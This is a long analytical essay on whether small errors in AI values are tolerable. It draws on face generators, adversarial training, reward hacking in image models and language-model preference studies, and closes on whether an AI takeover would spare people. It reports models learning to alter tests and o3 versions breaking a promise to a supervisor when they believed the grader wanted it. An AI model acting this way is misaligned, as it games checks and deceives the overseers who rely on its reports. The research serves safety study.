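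A network that scores faces takes in a picture and returns a number, but people can also use it to make pictures. A program starts with any image, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the score, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. Google's DeepDream used this method in 2015 to exaggerate whatever patterns a network detected in a photograph, and it filled skies with eyes and dogs' faces.

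A utility function is a kind of scorer, and an optimiser searches for the highest score. Grace's evidence comes from samplers.

### The most face-like image

Soares's reply to Grace on Twitter included "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He later explained that AI systems can work out what a face is, but that the most face-like thing possible, by their standards, doesn't look much like a human face.

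One commenter found the request confused. The commenter wrote that a machine learning researcher would take it to mean the face at the most probable point of the generator's latent space, which is the centre, where every random number is zero. The commenter tried this with StyleGAN2-ADA, a GAN of the same family as the one behind the website, and got a normal face.

The test does show some robustness. StyleGAN2's latent has 512 numbers, and nearly all random draws lie between 20 and 25 units from the centre, so the generator made a normal face at the centre from an input unlike those in its training. But the test involved no search for a high score. The centre is where the probability density of the random draws is highest, which need not be where any judge would find the picture most face-like.

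Another commenter explained the difference with essays. Someone who wants a really good essay wants the one that scores highest on quality, so they need a reliable way to tell good essays from bad ones. The most probable essay would be no use to them, because it would be a single word or, after an adjustment for length, the same word repeated.

Supporters of Grace's argument replied that diffusion models don't maximise face-likeness, however much computing power goes into them, and that more training only makes the faces more realistic. The commenter with the essay example agreed, but said this was why face generators are a poor comparison. People want a function that assigns utilities to outcomes so that they, or an AI, can search for outcomes with high utility. The function therefore has to stay accurate under a process that in effect searches for its mistakes, which is much harder than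 being accurate on typical examples.

These two demands can differ greatly. Suppose a scorer is right about every face except for one defective type, which makes up a millionth of a generator's pictures and gets the highest score of all. Someone who draws a hundred pictures has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing a defective one. With the same generator and scorer, someone who draws a million pictures and keeps the one with the highest score has a 63% chance of keeping a defective one. With ten million draws, the chance is 99.995%.

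The two sides also disagreed about which failure to fear. Many image generators combine a diffusion model that proposes plausible images with a scorer that steers them towards a description. One supporter of Grace's argument suggested that an AI could plan in the same way, with a model of plausible futures in place of the diffusion model. The supporter acknowledged that turning up the scorer's influence gives plans that score higher but are less realistic. An unrealistic plan would fail, though, so the supporter thought the equivalent of a grotesque face was the wrong thing to worry about. The danger would be a very good model of futures paired with a scorer too weak to tell good plans from bad ones, which would be like asking for a picture of a happy person and getting an extremely realistic picture of a corpse. The supporter's remedy was to keep improving the scorer along with the model.

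The critic answered that this kind of steering gives up quality to make images more typical. The loss is small for faces, which are common in photographs. But the critic predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would have trouble producing a good face, whichever classifier steered it. Similarly, the best futures may be unlike anything a model of today's world was trained on.

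Another commenter rejected the idea that agents maximise their own concepts, arguing that someone who wants a good relationship doesn't search for whatever would most strongly trigger their concept of one. This argument concerns how AI agents will choose. It leaves open how well their concepts would identify good outcomes if they did search that way.

### What the faces do support

One commenter thought Soares had missed Grace's point, which was that learned models of faces don't leave out anything important, though one might have expected them to. On this reading, she was not claiming that discriminators can withstand a determined search.

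The evidence for this narrower claim is good. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 blog essay on the robustness of neural networks, accepts it and adds an example from language. English speakers conventionally order adjectives by opinion, size, age and then colour. Language models follow this rule, although their designers never programmed it in and need not know it. The essay concludes that omission looks less likely with current methods, but other errors remain possible.

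Even so, a sampler can easily learn a feature that every example shares, while a scorer may not learn how much that feature matters. Nearly every photograph of a face shows a nose, so noses are among the easiest things for a generator to learn. Nearly every human life contains some novelty, so a model that imitated human lives would probably include it too. But people's choices among such lives reveal little about how bad a life without novelty would be, so an AI that learns a utility function from those choices may get this wrong. A discriminator avoids this problem because it is also trained on the generator's early failures, which may well include faces without noses.

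Yudkowsky had earlier argued about faces with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard proposed training machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then building what they learned into more intelligent machines as their values. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence with such values would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied in 2006 that by then machines would recognise expressions better than people do, so the smiley faces would not fool them.

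Commenters on Grace's essay disagreed about what this objection had been. One said that people in Yudkowsky's circle had spent a decade explaining that an AI will know what people value but won't care. Another quoted Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, which calls the real problem "one of communication", because no training data can fully mark out a category such as "good". If that was the problem, face generators count against Yudkowsky's view, since neural networks have proved good at learning categories that nobody can define. In the same essay, Yudkowsky doubted that a neural network could learn to produce winning chess moves from records of won and lost games. The second commenter thought that DeepMind's AlphaZero does roughly this, but the first pointed out that such systems also depend on search and on playing against themselves.

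The more pessimistic of the two granted that the AI systems of 2022 were surprisingly good at picking up human concepts, but thought the important question was whether AI would understand goodness while people could still change its goals. If a good model of human values formed only after the AI had settled on other goals, it would not help.

### Judging a face and judging a future

Ronny Fernandez, who had asked Soares for a response, discussed Grace's essay with the researcher Ege Erdil in a recorded conversation. Fernandez thought the part about values was the strongest in the essay, and Erdil thought it was the weakest.

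Erdil asked whether anyone would trust the face generator enough to let an arbitrarily powerful optimiser rely on what it had learned about faces. Fernandez answered that he would trust it to draw a face even if the whole world depended on the drawing. Erdil replied that this only tests the model on the task it was trained for. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, for example, was trained only to win. When it is far ahead, it plays moves that look random because it will win anyway, so it is a poor guide for someone who wants to know the best move. It also plays badly from positions that never arise in real games.

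The two then compared how much harm mistakes can do. Erdil guessed that a million faces from the website would include one or two very unrealistic ones. These do no harm, and the developers can use them to improve the model. But if an AI makes a mistake in a decision with enormous consequences, there may be no second attempt, and a low average error rate doesn't limit the damage a single mistake can do.

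They agreed most fully that people judge faces more reliably than they judge plans or futures. People recognise faces almost perfectly, so a picture that looks like a face to them nearly always is one. But a plan or a future can look good to people and be terrible. For example, if an AI is guarding a diamond, people may see every sign that the diamond is still in the room when it has gone. Erdil added that fooling the person who judges the result may even be easier than doing the task, because predicting one person's reaction can be simpler than predicting the world.

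Another commenter objected that people aren't perfect at recognising faces either, and suggested a better contrast might be that people agree much more about what counts as a face than about what counts as a good world.

Fernandez concluded from Grace's essay that the obstacle was finding out whether an outcome is really good. The complexity of human values no longer seemed to be the obstacle, because machine learning handles complex functions well. He thought a network that recognised good futures as well as the GAN recognises faces would very likely prevent the worst outcomes. Erdil was less confident but agreed that it would be pretty good, and pointed out that current face generators are as good as they are partly because people noticed and fixed earlier mistakes.

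Fernandez also suggested giving a low score to any world that people feel unsure about. Erdil answered that an AI could propose worlds that people feel sure about but misjudge. This is the same problem as the sensor tampering that Jenner and Treutlein describe.

They still disagreed about how much a rare failure matters. Fernandez, who had feared that about 70% of superintelligence runs would aim at a worthless world, would be happy if only one in a million went wrong. Erdil would not be, because people will run many such systems on many decisions. But he thought a failure would more likely leave some important human value distorted or weighted wrongly, which could be very harmful without making the future worthless.

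Erdil also objected to Grace's d, the single number for how far an AI's values are from human ones, because any two value systems that differ materially will disagree a lot about some possible world. To account for this, Fernandez proposed defining d by comparing how much a person would value the universe if their own values controlled it with how much they would value it if the other values did. By this measure, both expected d to be very large even between Erdil's values and Fernandez's.

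### Searching for a high score

Early work on images that a scorer gets wrong mostly looked for adversarial examples, which look ordinary to people but which a network misclassifies. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes several of these experiments, and one of them supports Erdil's point about averages particularly well.

Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres a point was on. The spheres had radii 1 and 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. After a million training points, the network made no errors on 10 million new ones. But the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid, and most of its axes were the wrong length, so it crossed one sphere or the other. The network therefore misclassified some points on the spheres, but random sampling had almost no chance of finding them.

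Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that such errors can come from real patterns. They altered pictures slightly so that one network misclassified them, for example taking a bird for a bicycle. They then trained a new network only on these pictures, labelled with the first network's wrong answers. The new network did well on ordinary photographs, so the invisible changes must contain patterns that help to distinguish real birds from real bicycles, although people don't use them.

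One defence is adversarial training. For each training image, an attacker looks for the change, up to some maximum size, that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns from the altered image. Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained a network this way on handwritten digits. It resisted attacks until the changes reached a size of about 4, and changes that large also made sense to people. For example, the attacker turned a 9 into a 4 or a 7 by removing part of the loop.

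Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo repeated the idea with photographs. They measured a change by the distance between the two images, treating each pixel value as a coordinate. Two typical photographs in their collection are about 130 apart. They trained classifiers against changes of size 1, 3 or 10, then searched for changes of up to 30 that altered the classifiers' answers. People who saw the altered photographs for up to 0.8 seconds changed their answers too, while random changes of size 30 had no effect on people's answers.

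Soares's prediction therefore doesn't hold for every scorer. An image that scores highly with a robust network can look right to people, because the network relies on more of the features that people use. But the experiment also supports a worry about the people who supply the data from which an AI learns values. If a search against a network can find small changes that mislead them, their judgement has weak spots too.

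Adversarial training is also hard to extend from pictures to futures. As one commenter on the essay pointed out, it requires a limit on what the attacker may do and a correct label for every altered example. A superintelligence that reshapes the world has no such obvious limit, and people would be slow to judge enormous numbers of strange futures and might judge them wrongly. In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that larger networks and more data would make adversarial training work, while Yudkowsky expected that a powerful intelligence would still find errors. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* leans towards Christiano's view because of the Gaziv experiment, but says it may be too early to tell.

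More recent work uses scorers to make whole pictures. The usual scorer is CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text. *Generating Physically Sound Designs from Text and a Set of Physical Constraints* (2026) describes it as a "visual judge". A program starts with a blank canvas and repeatedly adjusts it to raise CLIP's score for a fixed text.

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) does this with three CLIP models at once and gets varied pictures in many styles. Besides the score for the picture's description, its target includes corrections for how the result looks. It adds 0.3 times the score for a phrase about high-quality rendering. It subtracts 0.3 times the score for "Optical Character Recognition", to discourage written text, and the same for "multiple exposure", to discourage overlapping images. Optimising a picture against a scorer can thus give good results if several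 scorers have to agree and someone has penalised the known failures. People can add such penalties because they can see stray text in a picture, but they may not be able to see what is wrong with a future that only looks good.

In the argument over Soares's reply, one commenter predicted that searching harder for images that a discriminator classifies as faces would produce something horrifying. A supporter of Grace's argument answered that people could do this but usually don't. That answer is now out of date, because developers routinely improve image generators with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the generator to score higher on a reward model. This model is a network that estimates how much people would like a picture or how well it matches its description.

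The method has a well-known failure called reward hacking. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it as a rise in reward scores while people judge the images to be worse. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied rewards for beauty or human preference and rewards for agreement with the description. Across different reward models, training produced images with visible artifacts that still scored highly. Combining several rewards only partly solved the problem. Adding a reward model trained on a small, carefully chosen set of examples to penalise artifacts made the images considerably more realistic.

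These generators began as samplers that had learned what pictures look like, and they got worse because they were optimised for a reward that didn't cover everything people care about. The original model may have captured every dimension of what people value, while the reward omitted one. The additional reward restored that dimension, which people could recognise and label. The evidence from image generators is therefore mixed, since sampling rarely leaves out anything obvious but optimising a learned score often damages something the score doesn't measure.

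### Good faces that are all the same

Grace and Soares both judge pictures one at a time. This is enough if the value of a collection is the sum of the values of its members, which is another form of additive separability, across instances instead of dimensions. This assumption fails for anyone who wants a collection of portraits to show different people.

The same assumption hides the loss in Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom, which replays one excellent experience over and over. Each replay is as good as the first, so someone inspecting that future would notice the flaw only by comparing different moments.

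The strength of the analogy between generated faces and learned values depends on what a face stands for. If a face stands for a whole future, its features correspond to joy, knowledge and novelty, and the generator's success is encouraging because it has learned how the parts of a face fit together, including complements such as a matching pair of eyes. If a face stands for one experience within a future, novelty is a property of the whole collection of faces, so even any number of realistic individual faces would not show that an AI has learned to value novelty.

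Mode collapse is a well-known failure of this kind in GANs. An ordinary discriminator scores one picture at a time. If the generator finds one face that reliably gets a high score, it can do well by producing little else, and every picture may still be realistic. The discriminator may then learn to reject that face, and the generator often moves to another one. One remedy is to give the discriminator several pictures together, so that it can detect when they are too similar. The score then depends on how the pictures relate to one another, so it is no longer separable across instances.

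Optimising a score can cause a similar collapse even when the score is almost exactly right. Suppose real faces fall into ten equally common types, and a scorer gives 0.91 to the first type and 0.90 to the rest. An optimiser that maximises the average score produces only the first type, whereas a faithful sampler produces each type 10% of the time.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original mix. Let the optimiser maximise the average score minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its own mix and the real one, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best share for each type is then proportional to

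real share × e^(score/λ)

The first type becomes e^(0.01/λ) times as common as each of the others, which is about 2.7 times if λ is 0.01 and about 22,000 times if λ is 0.001.

We can calculate the value of the lost variety by treating the ten types as ten dimensions, each with a weight of 0.1, in the constant-elasticity function. The resulting figures come from the formulas, not from published results.

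| How the generator chooses | Share of the first type | Average score | Value kept at elasticity 2 | Value kept at elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful sampling | 10% | 0.901 | 100% | 100% |
| Optimising, λ = 0.01 | 23% | 0.902 | 97% | 94% |
| Optimising, λ = 0.001 | 99.96% | 0.910 | 11% | 0.1% |
| Optimising, no penalty | 100% | 0.910 | 10% | 0% |

The average score rises by only 1% from the top row to the bottom, while the value of the collection falls by 90% or more. If the types are perfect substitutes, the value doesn't fall. Few people would care this much about variety in a collection of portraits, but many would care about the variety of experiences in a future.

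The damage in the table comes from a combination error, in which the optimiser adds up the scores of faces that are worth more as a varied set. This can happen even if each face is scored correctly. The first type might really be 1% better than the others.

Real image generators also lose variety when developers optimise them for a reward. *PAST* (2026) reports that such a generator can maximise its score while its pictures lack diversity or authenticity. If the reward overemphasises beauty, for instance, the pictures may have distorted structures, lose detail or show uniform patterns. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) compares its own training method with an earlier one, TDPO, at similar reward scores. Pictures from its own method stay varied and match their descriptions, while pictures from TDPO lose much of that variety and accuracy. A developer who looked only at the reward would therefore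 not know which generator had lost its variety.

*PAST* reduces reward hacking by adding rewards for exploration during the intermediate steps in which the generator removes noise. In visual tests, these rewards reduced hacking even when used alone. They work much as Yudkowsky thinks boredom may have worked in evolution.

A defender of Grace's argument can reply that faithful sampling preserves variety, as the top row of the table shows. A generator that reproduces the mix of real faces needs no explicit preference for variety, because the photographs are already varied. An AI that continued human history as people would might likewise produce varied lives without having learned how much novelty is worth.

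The reply works only if the AI keeps drawing new samples. A program that generates one typical face and prints a million copies has sampled correctly but produced no variety. An AI that chose one typical good day and repeated it would make the same mistake. To avoid this, it would have to sample whole lives or histories, which contain variety.

Imitation also limits what an AI can achieve. Erdil argued that a model that learns only which actions people would take can be faster and cheaper than people, but will repeat their mistakes and cannot find good plans that they wouldn't think of. A supporter of Grace's argument answered that an AI could go beyond human examples by learning from simulations of its own plans, though the plans would become more and more biased towards whatever its scorer rewards. Developers of image generators face the same choice between imitation and reward. They use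 rewards to get pictures that people like better than typical samples, and each increase in the reward's influence moves them further down the table.

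## Which errors training leaves in language models

A language model is trained in the same two ways as an image generator. It first learns to imitate human text by predicting it. Developers then adjust it to score well with a grader, which may be a person, a program or another model. The tolerance argument holds only if the errors left by this training are all weight errors, since an omission or a combination error can destroy all the value.

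### What a low training error leaves open

Training measures error as an average over its examples, whereas the 2ε bound needs the largest error on any outcome the AI could reach. How far the average can mislead depends on how differently the AI behaves from the people in the examples:

average error on what the AI brings about ≤ K × average error in training

where K is the largest factor by which the AI makes any outcome more common than it was in the examples. A faithful imitator has a K of 1. An AI that always brings about an outcome found in one of every 10,000 examples has a K of 10,000, so an average training error of only 0.0001 allows it an average error of 1, the whole of a scale from 0 to 1. If the outcome never occurs in the examples, K has no limit.

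### When a means counts as an end

Wide data coverage is not enough either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives an example in which an AI stops for good at a step on the way to its goal, even though there are only three states and the data can cover all of them. The common state gives a reward of 0, the intermediate state gives −1, and the goal gives a large reward M. When the AI tries to leave the common state, it rarely succeeds. From the intermediate state it can stay or go on to the goal, and from the goal it always returns to the common state. People want the highest average reward over time.

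Let M be 100, and let each attempt to leave the common state have a 1 in 100 chance of success. An AI that pursues the goal spends about 100 moments in the common state, one at the intermediate step and one at the goal, and starts again. As before, the learned reward is wrong only at the intermediate step, where it gives M/20, or 5, instead of −1. The averages below are calculated from this set-up, not taken from published results.

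| What the AI does | True reward per moment | Learned reward per moment |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps returning to the goal | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stays at the intermediate step | −1 | 5 |

The AI stays at the intermediate step forever, which is the worst policy available. A much smaller error would have the same effect, since any learned reward above 0.99 at that step is enough. That is an error of about 2 on a scale from −1 to 100, or about 2%. The 2ε bound still holds, but it is too loose to help here. The AI can collect the reward of 100 only about once in 102 moments, so the best and worst policies differ by less than 2 in reward per moment, which is about the size of the error.

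This is closest to a weight error, because the AI values the goal correctly but also puts a positive weight on something that people want only as a means. The damage is severe because the reward is a plain sum over time. If returns to time in each state diminished, the AI would have some reason to move on, as with the robot that had to choose between two squares.

The paper also describes how ordinary training could produce such an error. Developers often learn a reward function by showing people two short clips of behaviour and asking which is better. People tend to prefer the clip that ends in a promising position, even if nothing good has happened yet, but the standard method assumes that they judge only what happens within the clips. If each clip is a single move and the comparisons link every state, then with unlimited data the best-fitting reward for a state is the future reward expected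 from it, plus a constant. With the numbers above, the intermediate step would score about 97 points more than the common state, and the goal about 99 more, because the goal is one move away from the step. This learned reward predicts people's choices perfectly, yet the AI that maximises it stays at the step, which is the worst possible policy.

The paper describes a 2018 experiment on Atari games in which something like this happened. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a reward learned from human judgements climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The paper's more practical example, an AI therapist, is hypothetical. Treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder may ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, and later for longer. An AI that had learned to value the short abstentions for their own sake might repeat them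 indefinitely, because a cured patient would leave and the abstentions would end.

Marklund and colleagues approach the problem from the other direction and ask how much information developers would have to supply to make a fixed goal about outcomes safe. Their lower bound, in bits, is

(1/a) × D

Here a is a very capable AI's highest chance of bringing about any particular outcome it aimed for, averaged over the circumstances it might face. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the results of pursuing an arbitrary goal fall further below the safe level. If the safe level is 0.5, an arbitrary goal yields 0.01 and a is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, so developers would need at least about 2.3 million such choices. For a coding agent whose outcomes are long records of events, Marklund and colleagues think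 the requirement could reach millions or billions of terabytes.

The theorem assumes that we can learn nothing about the worth of one outcome from the worth of any other. A defender of the tolerance argument can reasonably reject this assumption for language models, whose main strength is generalising from examples. Marklund and colleagues relax it by allowing groups of outcomes with equal worth. They argue that this helps little when the outcomes in a group tend to be possible or impossible together, because the group is then no easier to reach than any one of its members.

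### Skewed exchange rates

These results show which errors training could leave in a language model. To find the actual errors, several groups have treated models as if they were consumers and inferred their values from their choices.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question in both orders. They then fitted a number to each outcome, so that a wider gap between two numbers means a more reliable choice. These numbers fitted the choices of larger models better. The largest models preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in fewer than 1% of sampled triples.

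They then estimated exchange rates between goods. Each option was a quantity of one good, such as the lives of N people from one country, and they fitted a curve of the form a × ln N + b to each good. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, one life in Japan came out as worth roughly ten in the United States, and the model's own wellbeing as worth more than that of a middle-class American.

Valuing Japanese lives above American ones looks like a weight error, since the model gives some value to both, but the error is large. An AI that acted on a rate of ten to one would save one person from Japan rather than nine Americans, eight fewer lives than it could have saved. Larger models also had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect comes from training on overlapping text. If so, developers cannot find a shared skew by comparing models.

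Models also weigh smaller things differently. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered six models between €0.10 and €1,000 to put up with four kinds of inconvenience, and found that the price each model accepted half the time varied considerably. Most of the models also undervalued or rejected some offers of money that involved no inconvenience, which no choice of weights on money and inconvenience would explain.

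### What the measurements miss

The finding about lives depends heavily on how the question is asked. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison using a rating scale with and without a neutral midpoint. When GPT-4o could choose the midpoint, it valued lives equally. In the same paper, reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of the full text, often changed models' answers to survey questions by more than the typical difference between countries.

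*Mind the Gap* (2026) gives similar evidence. When 24 language models could say that they had no preference or that it depended, they did so in between 48.2% and 100% of questions about their stated preferences. A forced choice can therefore turn indifference into an apparent ranking. This criticism doesn't make the exchange rates irrelevant, because an AI spending a budget can't answer "it depends". If it treats lives as perfect substitutes, even a slight preference could decide where all the money goes.

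A ranking without circles also gives little information about how much each item is valued. Someone may consistently prefer a holiday to a bicycle and a bicycle to a book without having a settled view of their worth in money. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that no single set of values fits a model's answers to different types of question, even when the items and the money scale stay the same. An exchange rate inferred from one type of question may therefore not apply to another.

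The most serious doubt is whether these preferences have any effect. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the fitting with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

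Work the models did for outcomes they ranked higher won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is no better than chance. The models could do better, since adding a plain instruction to try hard produced work that won 76.8% of comparisons against work from the same prompt without it. Their work got worse when the prompt attached a harmful cause, of a kind that training might have taught any model to avoid.

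This weakens the evidence for both sides. If the fitted utilities reflect only a habit of answering questions, then a skewed exchange rate doesn't show that a model would sacrifice Americans, nor does a sensible-looking one show that its goals are nearly right. People don't write better essays for every cause they favour either, so a model that doesn't may still have real preferences. But the fragility thesis is about what an AI would optimise for, and choices between pairs of sentences are only indirect evidence of that.

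### Values that depend on a grader

A second body of evidence concerns larger changes. Training a model on something narrow can make it misbehave broadly, which is called emergent misalignment. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which rewarding models for behaviour their developers did not intend could have this effect. Training on open cheating made models misbehave on prompts unlike those used in training. Changing the prompts so that the rewarded behaviour is also the intended behaviour partly prevents this misbehaviour.

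Such a change is hard to describe as a small drift in a set of weights, because several kinds of conduct change at once, in situations the training never touched. If every training error stayed local and small, one would expect the opposite. The change is not clearly an omission either, since misbehaviour on some prompts does not show that a model has lost a value. Different prompts reduce the effect, which suggests that much depends on what the model takes its training to be about.

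A model that wants what its developers want and a model that wants whatever its grader rewards will behave identically as long as the developers and the grader agree, so training has nothing to correct. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about those preferences. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, including memos and news articles, in which the grader preferred one thing and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. None of the documents described how AI models behave. If each copy then did what its own documents said the grader preferred, that was evidence of reward-seeking.

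They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool and then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
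|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The leadership's supposed wishes were always the opposite of the grader's, so the late version mostly sided with the grader against its developers. A test on falsifying reports showed the same pattern. So did 14 coding tests where the dispute was only about style, such as single or double quotation marks, although the increase was weaker on some. When the dispute was between two authorities other than the grader, the gap stayed flat or changed much less over the run.

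Learning to cheat seems to make models more inclined to do what they believe the grader wants. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on coding tasks where it learned to alter the tests instead of solving the problem. When the models believed that the grader wanted a particular stylistic feature, the original model's use of it rose by 33 percentage points and the cheating model's by 86. In a second pair of models, based on Kimi K2.5, the effect rose only from 2 points to 15.

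Of the three kinds of error, this comes closest to an omission. If a model is honest only when honesty earns reward, honesty is a means for it, as money is for most people, and is missing from what it values for its own sake. In training it would behave like a model that cared about honesty, and the omission would appear only when the grader rewarded something else or was absent. The error also reverses the one in the three-state example, where a means became an end.

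The evidence doesn't show that honesty was missing altogether. The late version still kept its promise 13% of the time when it believed that the grader wanted the opposite, which is consistent with either a small weight on honesty or none. The increase over training comes from a single run of one family of models, and the tasks were mostly short programming exercises. The documents may also have had side effects. Both sets made the early version break its promise less often, probably because they mentioned honesty so much. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right authority, but did worse with the model trained to please users.

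### Substitutes or jointly necessary?

It is not known whether language models treat values as substitutes or as jointly necessary. The exchange-rate studies can't show which, because each option is a quantity of one good, not a mixture. If GPT-4o's value for a mixture were the sum of the fitted curves, the elasticity of substitution would be 1 and every good would be essential. But the studies didn't test whether the curves add or whether they hold for quantities near zero.

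The nearest thing to a direct test is an economic game in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), a study since updated with models from 2024. The model plays a person who divides money between itself and someone else. In one game it can give 400 and keep 600, or give 700 and keep 300. The totals are equal, so a player who adds the two amounts is indifferent. A player who cares most about whoever gets least takes the first option, but so does a selfish player, and it takes several games to separate the motives. Over 100 plays of each game, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model tended to choose the larger total, as a player who adds would, while Llama 3 70B was more selfish. But adding is often defensible for money split between two people, so these results are weak evidence about how models weigh joy and novelty in one life.

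Risk aversion offers indirect evidence about complementarity, because the same mathematics describes both. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated risk preferences from models' choices and found that they differed by nearly a factor of four between model families. The method also recovered two levels of risk aversion that the researchers had trained into a model. So the curvature of learned values, and not only their weights, can vary considerably between developers' models. Nobody has shown that a model's risk aversion carries over to how it combines different goods.

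Benchmarks that require a model to balance several objectives test behaviour more directly. *BioBlue* (2025) gives models long tasks modelled on biology and economics, including some with a target level that it is harmful to exceed. The models appear to balance the objectives at first, but over a long interaction they drift towards "unbounded and single-metric maximisation". This looks like a combination error, the same one that the plain sum produces. But a model that lost track of its instructions or fell into repeating its last action could drift in the same way, so the cause may not lie in its values.

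Developers can introduce a combination error into a model through the rule they use to combine several rewards, which is usually a weighted sum. Suppose one reply to an upset customer scores 0.9 for warmth and 0.3 for practical help, and another scores 0.55 for both. An equally weighted sum favours the first reply, but the minimum of the two scores favours the second. Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, trained a model on pairs of replies ranked by each reply's lower score. Their rule belongs to the constant-elasticity family with equal weights, in which p = 1 gives the plain sum and the minimum is the limit as p approaches minus infinity.

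In conversations meant to give emotional support, the lower of the two scores rose on average from 0.37 to 0.64, and the gap between them fell from 0.26 to 0.16. In price negotiations, the lower score rose from 0.583 to 0.657. These gains are measured against the starting model, not against one trained on the sum of the scores, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from training on the minimum. One model scored both the training replies and the results.

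When developers train a model on a sum of rewards, the damage varies. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports on English-to-Japanese translation with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Ordinary reinforcement learning on Llama 3 8B raised readability from 0.89 to 0.92 and lowered accuracy from 0.59 to 0.57. On Qwen2.5 7B it raised readability without lowering accuracy. The trade-off on Llama is slight, the sort that an error in the weights would produce. Leaving a reward out does more damage. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), models trained only to be helpful scored best on helpfulness and poorly on harmlessness, and those trained only to be harmless did the reverse. The researchers chose to leave those rewards out, so the result doesn't show how often training drops a value that the data contain.

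A proper test would have models choose between mixtures of values. Suppose a model has to choose between a life with 9 units of joy and 1 of novelty and a life with 4 of each. Someone who adds the two prefers the first life, by 10 to 8, and someone who multiplies them prefers the second, by 16 to 9. To find out whether novelty is essential, the test would have to lower it to zero and raise joy until the model switched, if it ever did. But *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that many different utility functions can fit the same finite set of choices, even perfectly consistent ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) advises treating consistency tests on language models as diagnostics, not as evidence of a stable utility function. And since the models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment did not work harder for what they said they preferred, the test would have to observe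 how a model divides a real budget over a long task.

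## Whether an AI that cares a little about people leaves them a little

Suppose training goes badly wrong, and the AI that ends up controlling the world has a faint concern for people but otherwise has goals that mostly mean nothing to them. Some researchers think this concern could be enough for most of humanity to survive, because an AI with the resources of many galaxies would give up almost nothing by sparing people. Unlike Grace's tolerance argument, this one applies even if the AI's values are almost entirely wrong, but people would get only a tiny share of the future.

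Paul Christiano set out the argument in reply to Soares's 2023 essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, which claimed that an AI with no interest in people would kill them because it would use the Sun and Earth's living matter for energy. Christiano thought complete indifference unlikely. He guessed that killing everyone would gain the AI only between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources, mostly because keeping Earth habitable would slow its growth by perhaps a month. He argued that even a tiny preference about whether people live or die would therefore determine whether the AI killed them.

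Christiano pointed out that people would spend much more than a trillionth of humanity's resources, about $100 a year, on things they barely care about, such as respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. In another exchange with Soares, he added that an AI's preferences may be a messy mixture, and that the more parts the mixture has, the more likely it is that at least one of them is kind.

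Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, similarly estimated in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that keeping people alive would take well under a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping only digital copies of their brains might take about a trillionth.

### What a faint concern buys

Suppose an AI has one unit of resources to divide between people and its own ends. It gives people a weight of e = 0.01 and its own ends a weight of 0.99, and adds the two terms.

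If each term is proportional to the resources spent on it, people get nothing, because a unit of resources is worth 0.99 to the AI when spent on its own ends and 0.01 when spent on people, however much each already has. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay compared this to someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, and who therefore buys peaches every time rather than buying apples 1% of the time.

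If both terms are logarithms, people get exactly the share e, or 1%. The first resources used for people are worth an enormous amount to the AI, and it keeps adding more until the next unit would be worth the same to it whether used for people or for its other goals.

Now let the AI's own ends stay proportional to resources while its concern for people follows a square root. If people get x, a little more for them adds value at the rate 0.01/(2√x), and a little more for the AI's own ends adds value at the rate 0.99. The AI stops where the two are equal:

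x = (0.01/1.98)² ≈ 0.0000255

People get about 0.0026% of the resources, roughly 400 times less than with logarithms. The table also shows the result when the AI's budget is 100 times larger. These figures are calculations from the model, not published results.

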